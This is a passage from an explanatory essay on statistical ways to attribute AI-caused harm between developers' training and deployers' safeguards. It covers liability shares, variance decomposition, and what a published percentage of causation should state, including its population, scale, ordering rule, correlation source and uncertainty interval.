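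Once there is a norm, a number is still useful for measuring how much harm a breach caused. Suppose the developer was required to achieve an h of 2% and the deployer a d of 0.05, and both fell short. Meeting both standards would have lowered F from 0.2% to 0.05%, a reduction of 0.15 percentage points. Either party alone could have lowered it by 0.1 points, so the joint reduction is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Dividing the 0.15 points between them requires a further rule, such as equal shares or full liability for each.

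A variance share can fail to show a breach of the law. If every company skipped a legally required test, the omission would explain none of the differences between their products.

### What a published share should state

Fisher warned in 1918 against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'", as Bourrat (2022) points out. Five details would make a published percentage much harder to misread:

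- The population: which systems the analyst included, over what period, and whether each product counts equally or in proportion to its use. For one unreleased system, the analyst should say that the variance describes uncertainty.
- The scale: F, ln F or an indicator for crossing a limit. *sensobol* (2021) cautions that variance may be a poor summary of a highly skewed output, which is a particular problem for F.
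- The order or rule that divides the shared variance. Saarela and Karvanen treat the order of the variables, and any grouping of them, as part of the definition of the quantity the analyst is estimating.
- The source of the correlation: whether one stage influences another, a developer trait influences both, release decisions select certain combinations, or the source is unknown. The evidence for this belongs beside the percentage.
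- An interval that reflects uncertainty about the correlation and the distributions as well as sampling error.

The interval can mislead readers who use it only to compare stages. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* proposes a strict test for rankings when several distributions are plausible.

Under the rule in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018), a factor is robustly the most important only if its lowest first-order index exceeds the highest index of every other factor. If the correlation between T and D could be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5, training's index for ln F ranges from 33% to 73% and the safeguards' from 8% to 63%. These ranges overlap, so training fails the test, even though it has the larger index at every correlation considered. Analysts should therefore also report whether the ranking changes with the correlation.

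A complete statement might read: "Among the current products of ten developers, weighted equally, training accounts for 73% of the variance of ln F (95% interval 45% to 87%, assuming the standard deviations are known). We place training first because costly training runs used up money meant for safeguards."
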